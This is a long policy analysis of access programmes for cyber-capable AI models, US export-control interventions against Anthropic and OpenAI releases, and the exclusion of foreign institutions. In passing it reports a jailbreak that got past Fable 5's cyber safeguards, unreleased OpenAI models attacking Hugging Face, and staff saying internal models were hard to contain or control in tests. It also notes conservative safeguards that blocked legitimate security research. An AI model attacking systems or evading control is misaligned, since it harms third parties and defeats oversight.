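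Anthropic replaced its handpicked list with an application system on 6 October 2026. It had already run a Cyber Verification Program with a single level of access for its less capable models. The new version has three levels, all of which include Mythos 5.2, and Glasswing members are moving to the highest. Life scientists apply through a separate programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for security work.

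OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a separate arrangement for a few organisations. Since August it has been called Daybreak and has had two levels.

| Level | Who can apply | What approval unlocks, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real, including with Mythos 5.2 |
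| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but normally not on GPT-6 Astra or the GPT-6.2 models |
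| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on all of these models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

To get Anthropic's lowest level of access, an individual shows a passport or similar document, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. To get the next level, a small penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also submit a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months, with the confidential parts blacked out, run background checks, and control its staff's devices.

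A firm in Nairobi could meet all those conditions. But approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so it would need a second approval to use Claude for clients. Those clients could receive finished reports but could not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic aims to decide on the first application within two weeks, though demand has slowed decisions.

Approved users face fewer safeguards but are monitored more closely. Anthropic keeps their requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default, automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people can review the flags. This is reasonable for a model that can write exploits, but it is a real difficulty for a foreign bank or ministry, because an American company then holds records that may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in its systems. Anthropic is preparing an option that would leave the data in cloud storage under the customer's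 control. Until then, only organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can avoid having their data kept.

Some activities, such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, are banned at every level. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can remove anyone who sells a service to customers without approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The US government can also end access, as the June 2026 directive showed. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5, it did so first for only a set of American organisations.

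OpenAI's checks are similar but its criteria are looser. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals can normally get only Blue, and they have had to use hardware security keys since September. Blue and Red customers may not pass their access on to their own customers, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

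OpenAI's two access levels differ greatly in what they allow. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main public model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers could use, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test around requests that its public models usually refuse, so the results understate Blue's value for routine defence, but they show that Blue offers almost nothing to someone who writes exploits to test a system.

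OpenAI has become more cautious as its models have improved. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI was putting less effort into restricting what its models could do and more into verifying who used them, and contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. In July, models that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities of the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that it also went first to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

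By December the contrast between the companies had nearly reversed for independent researchers. They can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work with reduced safeguards, but they face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What decides the selection

RUSI's complaint about accountability is now partly out of date, because Anthropic publishes which certificates, registrations and references it accepts for Red Team Access. OpenAI's criteria for its Blue and Red tiers are vaguer, so an applicant could not easily tell in advance whether it would pass.

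Decisions at the highest levels are the hardest to predict. Anthropic requires applicants for Specialized Access to show that they have authority to test critical systems and to explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. It reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target date. It has not published what the government looks at or whether the government can block an applicant. So if a German power grid operator wants to use Claude for its most dangerous tests, American officials take part in the review, but the German government has no comparable role in the published process.

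The US government was involved before this tier existed. Anthropic consulted the government before the June expansion, and in August said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was extending Glasswing together with "partners in the U.S. Government". Anthropic is therefore unlikely to admit an organisation to the top level against officials' wishes, though this does not prove that officials chose the members.

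The influence of commercial ties is harder to assess. All 11 named launch partners of Glasswing are headquartered in the United States. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic, and the first three also sell its models through their clouds. But choosing companies because their software runs most of the world's computers would have produced several of the same names. Through the $100 million in credits, Anthropic was also paying for partners to use the model, at least at first. The later tiers require a paid account, and subscribers on the cheapest paid plan need additional credits to use Mythos.

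Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect probably explains more. It favours the makers of software used worldwide, most of which are in a few rich countries. An attack on a water utility in a country of five million could not affect 100 million people, however badly it hurt that country. Anthropic did not treat 100 million as a minimum, since the figure applied to most partners but not all, and New Zealand, with about five million people, was among the countries reported. Still, a measure of worldwide damage will tend to put small countries last. They benefit indirectly when a partner fixes software they also use, but not when the weakness is in a system built for their own tax office.

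AI companies can help defenders who would never qualify for direct access by putting the model inside a security product. In August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. It is also working with security companies to run the model in their products. Customers get the results but cannot ask the model for an exploit, which lowers the risk of misuse. For a hospital with two IT staff, this is probably more useful than direct access.

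The companies are also subsidising some users. Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, in the United States and abroad. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's includes services as well as model use and each company values its own products.

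### The case for vetting and the objections

Both companies say they restrict cyber capabilities because attackers and defenders can use the same skills. For example, a model that can show a bank how to break into its own network can also show a thief how to do it. In June, Anthropic said it expected other developers to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to use that time to fix their software. It also acknowledged that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to everyone. It is harder to establish whether early access gives defenders a lasting advantage.

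OpenAI agreed about the danger but was wary of the role this gave the companies. In April the company argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that automated checks on identity and evidence of trustworthiness should replace case-by-case choices. The principle is good, but OpenAI has found it difficult to follow. Applicants for its newest cyber model now need one approval for Red and another for the model, and the decision depends partly on a judgement of their value to the security field.

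A June Axios article on the companies as kingmakers pointed out that selective access is also profitable, because the companies can keep dangerous abilities away from most people while selling them to customers who badly want them. Security vendors compete on the quality of the model behind their products, so admitting one and refusing its rival can shift business between them. There is no good evidence that either company has favoured customers in this way, but an outsider would struggle to find any because Anthropic will not name most of Glasswing's members.

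Some of the strongest opposition came from people close to the Trump administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's plan to win the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He was responding to the government's restrictions in June, but his argument also applies to the companies' restrictions. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, on a "collision course" between people who believe research should be open and people who believe AI progress is accelerating towards a singularity.

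Customers have complained too, mostly about being blocked from legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some legitimate security research. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted in July that businesses were still paying premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions.

Anthropic has conceded part of the accountability argument. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be ideal for running this work in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic still decides who gets in, with the US government helping at the top level. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, which makes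 the move to open applications look overdue.

### Models that stay inside the company

Vetting matters less if the strongest models have no outside users. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and employees used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell, so this was not necessarily a decision to withhold a finished product.

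Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

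OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. In these responses, neither company ruled out keeping its best models internal.

Under an internal-only policy, an American bank, a French ministry and a Kenyan university would all be unable to apply for access, and the companies would gain a large advantage over all three. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills describes a possible compromise in which the best models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Claude Security already works this way on a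 small scale. Under this compromise, customers abroad would depend on the developer to decide which problems its best model works on and who may see the answers.

Keeping models inside would not fully protect outsiders either. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased.

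## How the US government came to control access to finished models

Until the summer of 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their finished models, and the government mostly offered tests and advice. On its first day in office, the Trump administration had cancelled President Biden's requirement that companies share safety test results. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let officials examine their strongest models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. Between early June and early August, the government forced two of Anthropic's models offline, vetted the first customers for one of OpenAI's, and wrote unpublished rules for future models.

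### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), on 2 June. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory it should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and settled on a voluntary programme built around a classified test. In the order, Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.

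Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as a review before public release. A bank outside the partner group might therefore have to wait through the government's review and then the partners' early access.

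The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and state authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It has no equivalent instruction for hospitals or banks in allied countries.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it doesn't stop officials from using other laws, and a later clause preserves departments' existing authority. The order therefore left the Commerce Department's authority over exports unchanged.

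The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary "in form" but pointed to the classified benchmarks and review window it set up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified a possible weakness in the voluntary approach, since the government would miss important models if major developers declined to take part. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic learned that the government had substantial power that did not depend on it.

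### The letter of 12 June

The government's trust in Anthropic was already low. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk in response. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe a second quarrel, over Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted partners. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. According to a Washington Post report they cite, the company later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm the administration suspected of links to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic had released Fable 5.

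Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the company an is-informed letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline by 10 pm.

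In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before providing either of two models to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and quoted it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

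A person close to Anthropic told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both accounts could be partly true, because Amazon's finding came after the pre-release tests and the official was criticizing Anthropic's response to it.

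### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

The deemed-export rule normally restricts showing technology to foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick extended it to the use of a finished model, so a Canadian engineer in Chicago was barred from using the model just like one in Toronto, and so were Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad fairly quickly, but the block would have missed foreigners living in the United States. A developer can usually see where a connection comes from and which card pays for an account, but neither reveals the user's citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, because an American company may have staff of many nationalities on one subscription, or may have built Claude into a product for its own customers. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately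 and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Because a mistake could have brought criminal penalties, it switched off both models for everybody.

A longer deadline would probably have let some American customers keep their access. Anthropic now checks the identity of people who want its reduced-safeguard models, and it could have checked its largest corporate customers in a similar way within a few weeks. It would still have had to refuse access to most of the public or ask hundreds of millions of people for proof of citizenship. A nationality rule for a mass-market product is close to a general ban unless the company already checks the identity of all its users.

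### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, but resumed later that week. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

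Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, stayed offline, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went back into use. This makes sense if officials had decided that knowing the user mattered more than limiting the model. They would then have worried less about a power company on an approved list than about an anonymous subscriber, even if the subscriber's model refused most dangerous requests. The approved list gave foreign institutions very little access. Anthropic described the first recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

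The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new automated filter, or classifier, that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research.

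Anthropic did not regain full control over Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. On 30 June the company said that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. It no longer needed a licence to do this, but it had good reasons to consult the government.

### Whether the letter was legal

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

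The law firm Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported capabilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it doubts the rest of the government's argument. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. The letter treated the models as controlled technology but did not identify any item they were required for. The Diffusion Rule of 2025 had controlled only model weights, and BIS had never enforced it.

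The bigger problem is that Anthropic's customers never received the models. They sent requests to a data centre and got answers back. In advisory opinions on cloud computing published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the position that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

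Congress seems to have shared this view of the law. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending at the end of June, would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority. But a pending bill is weak evidence about existing law, because its sponsors may only want to remove doubt. The same caution applies to the Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June. Its sponsors said that current controls did not adequately cover foreign adversaries renting advanced chips through the cloud, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

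BIS's later conduct is more telling. When the administration wanted to restrict rented chips in November, it restricted the supply and use of the chips, which are physical goods and clearly within BIS's powers, instead of simply declaring that renting was an export. The drafters may have had practical reasons for this, but they could have made that simpler declaration if they had been confident in the June theory.

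The worldwide scope is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict users in every country, including close allies. The government could reply that a narrower rule would have been useless because a Chinese agent can open an account from Lisbon as easily as from Shanghai. That is a reasonable point about enforcement, but it would also justify a worldwide licence for almost any online service, which is a good reason to doubt that the provision reaches that far.

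On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether Commerce had completed the public notice and interagency review that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that the restriction was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had previously treated published computer code as protected speech.

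Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, brought the case that could have tested these arguments. It depended on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported the company's claim that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

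Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She is right that the dismissal settled nothing, since the court never ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Anthropic, which was negotiating with the same officials and had recently filed to go public, did not join the suit.

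### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would start with a limited preview because the government had asked for one. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The preview began on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic.

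OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It said it did not want this to become the "long-term default". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI submitted names, the government gave feedback, and customers needed clearance before they could use the model.

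Accounts of how hard the government pushed vary. Axios' source said that two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, had asked for the limit, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. The technology site The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against going ahead without more sign-offs. Axios' source denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general, and said it had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

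OpenAI thought the model was less dangerous than that comparison might suggest. In the company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in two major browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below its highest risk level.

On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a wide launch, which followed two days later. Testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and further meetings had come first, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official rejected the phrase "green light", saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release models. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman described a "collaborative back and forth"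 with Lutnick and Bessent.

The official may have been right about the law, because no public evidence shows that OpenAI received an order. But OpenAI agreed to the limit less than two weeks after Lutnick had shown he could take a competitor's models off the market in an evening, which gave the request much of the force of an order. A week after the GPT-5.6 launch, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House again denied giving approvals.

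### The August framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but the White House declined to release it. The order had made the test for covered models classified, but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer limits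 its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses the model.

The limit on employees is a sensible addition, because a developer can misuse or lose control of a model before anyone outside has heard of it. But the limit could also hinder developers, who use their newest models to write code and do research.

Officials did not let those present scan or photograph the final document, so a month later even the companies that agreed to it were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The document had no process for telling the public when an unreleased model causes harm. This omission was hard to explain because OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

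The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them once they are released. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports two opposite worries about this exemption. One is that it removes an obstacle for open developers trying to catch up and exempts from review the Chinese models that concern Washington most. The other, held by American open-weight companies, is that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Chinese developers would probably not have volunteered for an American review anyway, so the exemption reduces government oversight less than it appears to.

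Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from both left and right was demanding that the White House publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In August, Axios had been unable to find out whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. A ministry in an allied country therefore cannot find out whether it is eligible or which official to ask.

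### An emergency measure or a licensing system

The case for the June letter is that officials had to act quickly. The head of one of the world's largest cloud companies, which is also a major investor in Anthropic, had told them that the safeguards on the public version of Mythos 5 had failed. They had no quick way to check how bad the failure was, and delay might have helped an attacker. No American law lets the government order a company to pause an AI model within the United States, so they used the fastest power they had. They also withdrew the restrictions within three weeks.

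Anthropic's strongest objection is that the danger wasn't new. When it reproduced the results of the reported technique, it found that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but a coalition of leading security experts made the same argument, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A ban on foreigners could not keep the ability to find these flaws from China, because a Chinese model already had it. Officials could not have known this on 11 June, though they could probably have found out within a few days.

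Export control was also a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for a criminal in Ohio, whom Lutnick's letter did not cover. The rule stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American and had to block everyone.

Critics think the government has built a licensing system without passing a law. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the United States has had an informal one since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, predicted a policy more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Ball and Thierer usually favour light rules, and none of the three is a likely supporter of Anthropic's calls for regulation.

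The critics' reading fits the months after June better than the emergency reading does, though the word "licensing" overstates the case a little. Developers have released several stronger models since July, and the government has not publicly claimed a veto. An emergency could justify a letter without reasons on 12 June, but it is a much weaker justification for keeping the rules secret in October. Officials could also have let every developer know what was restricted, because BIS can put a new technology in a temporary control category with published technical limits, as Mayer Brown pointed out.

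In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a federal framework for frontier AI under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such a law would be public, so foreign customers could read it, although they would have no vote on it.

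## Which countries and institutions are left outside, and what they lose

As of early December 2026, no Commerce Department order restricts the public versions of American models. A shopkeeper in Nairobi and one in Lyon can both subscribe to Claude. The inequality is in who can buy large numbers of chips, who can use model versions with fewer safeguards, and whose government gets early warning of new dangers.

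The table sorts the outsiders into four groups, which overlap. Singapore, for instance, is a close security partner of the United States that now needs chip licences.

| Group | Chips | Weights of closed models | Use of a running model | The company's own terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargoed countries, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Mostly shut, apart from licensed sales of some older chips to China | Shut | No order in force, though sanctions block most sales to Iran and North Korea | Shut; Anthropic also refuses majority-owned subsidiaries abroad |
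| Countries that need chip licences, such as the Gulf states and the five named in the November rule | Licence needed; in the five, American buyers are exempt | Shut | Open, but Washington can close it | Public models open; vetted access by application |
| Allies with revocable access, such as Britain, Canada, France and Japan | Open, except for large rentals to Chinese companies | Shut | Open, but Washington can close it, as in June | Public models open; some organisations are vetted partners |
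| Countries with no known partner in any programme, such as Kenya | Usually open, but few buyers can afford a large cluster | Shut | Open, but Washington can close it | Public models open; vetted access by application |

The weights column is the same in every row because developers of closed models withhold the weights from Americans too. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access to running models after it lifted the June controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

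The last row has the weakest evidence, an incomplete list of countries from June. Anthropic began taking open applications in October and has not named the successful applicants, so a Kenyan bank may have joined since then.

### Britain's seat inside

Britain probably has the best position of any country that relies on American models. When Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public in April, Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate it at first, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. In a test by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to do so, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

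AISI also works closely with its American counterpart, CAISI. In July the two published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, four days before the date Moonshot AI had set for releasing the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with leading American models running without their usual safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

So the British government has a fairly good idea of what attackers may soon be able to do and can warn others, but that doesn't let a British hospital use the same model to test its own network. Some of the warnings can be given without special access. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, reported in March that the best public models could get through more than half of a realistic simulated attack, when 18 months earlier they had made almost no progress. A full attempt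 cost about £65, so a much smaller country could afford to repeat the test if it had people who knew how to build one.

Britain's access also depends on American goodwill. The June directive covered every foreign national and had no published exception for testers from friendly countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) includes allied safety institutes among the bodies that lose out when Washington restricts foreign access. Chatham House argues that such restrictions weaken the evidence and trust that countries would need in a crisis, and so do not improve America's own readiness.

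### ENISA's five-month wait

The European Union had more difficulty getting access. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, helps member states prepare for large attacks and had an obvious use for a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive blocked it days later, according to Chatham House. The partial reopening of 26 June covered only American organisations. On 1 July, after the controls had ended, the European Commission was still in discussions with Anthropic, which its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said he looked forward to "intensifying".

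ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, Regnier confirmed in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The negotiations took five months, according to the headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Financial Times' report in June that ENISA had access was therefore premature, or it described access that lasted a few days. In September, Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Anthropic has since moved on to 5.2.

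The American government is only partly to blame. Its licence requirement lasted 18 days out of those five months. Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with officials after that, and it is unclear what delayed access for the rest of the summer.

OpenAI was quicker. The Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, by the start of July, and ENISA received GPT-6 Astra before Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first reserved Astra's strongest hacking capabilities for trusted testers, and it isn't clear whether ENISA got them. Still, having two suppliers helped, and a country that only one company will deal with has less bargaining power.

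It would be hard to name an attack that ENISA would have stopped with an earlier start.

The clearer loss is in regulation. According to RUSI, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and bring in independent experts. Unlike the American review, this power has a published legal basis. But developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator, and the EU's code of practice asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, which may have made access easier to get, but it still had to negotiate for months to try one of these models.

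### Canada and the June shutdown

Canada is about as close an ally as the United States has. The Diffusion Rule put it in the top group for chips, and it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Even so, Canadians could not use the American models in June. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, called this "insane" when the chips used to make such models could still reach China through loopholes. McGuire said the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on business inside the United States. McGuire also thought some of Anthropic's own foreign staff had probably lost access to the model they worked on.

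During the shutdown, Five Eyes intelligence agencies jointly warned that the threat from frontier AI was months away, not years. They advised organisations to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A Canadian company could not have followed this advice with the strongest model available.

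Until 26 June an American company couldn't either. ENISA then waited about 11 weeks longer than the first American organisations.

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts, as Woodward and Rogoyski stress. The damage in June was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have built much on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The best-known case of interrupted work is that of the Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech, the company that sued. The losses would be much larger if Washington cut off a model that hospitals and tax offices had relied on for a year.

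### Allies at two summits

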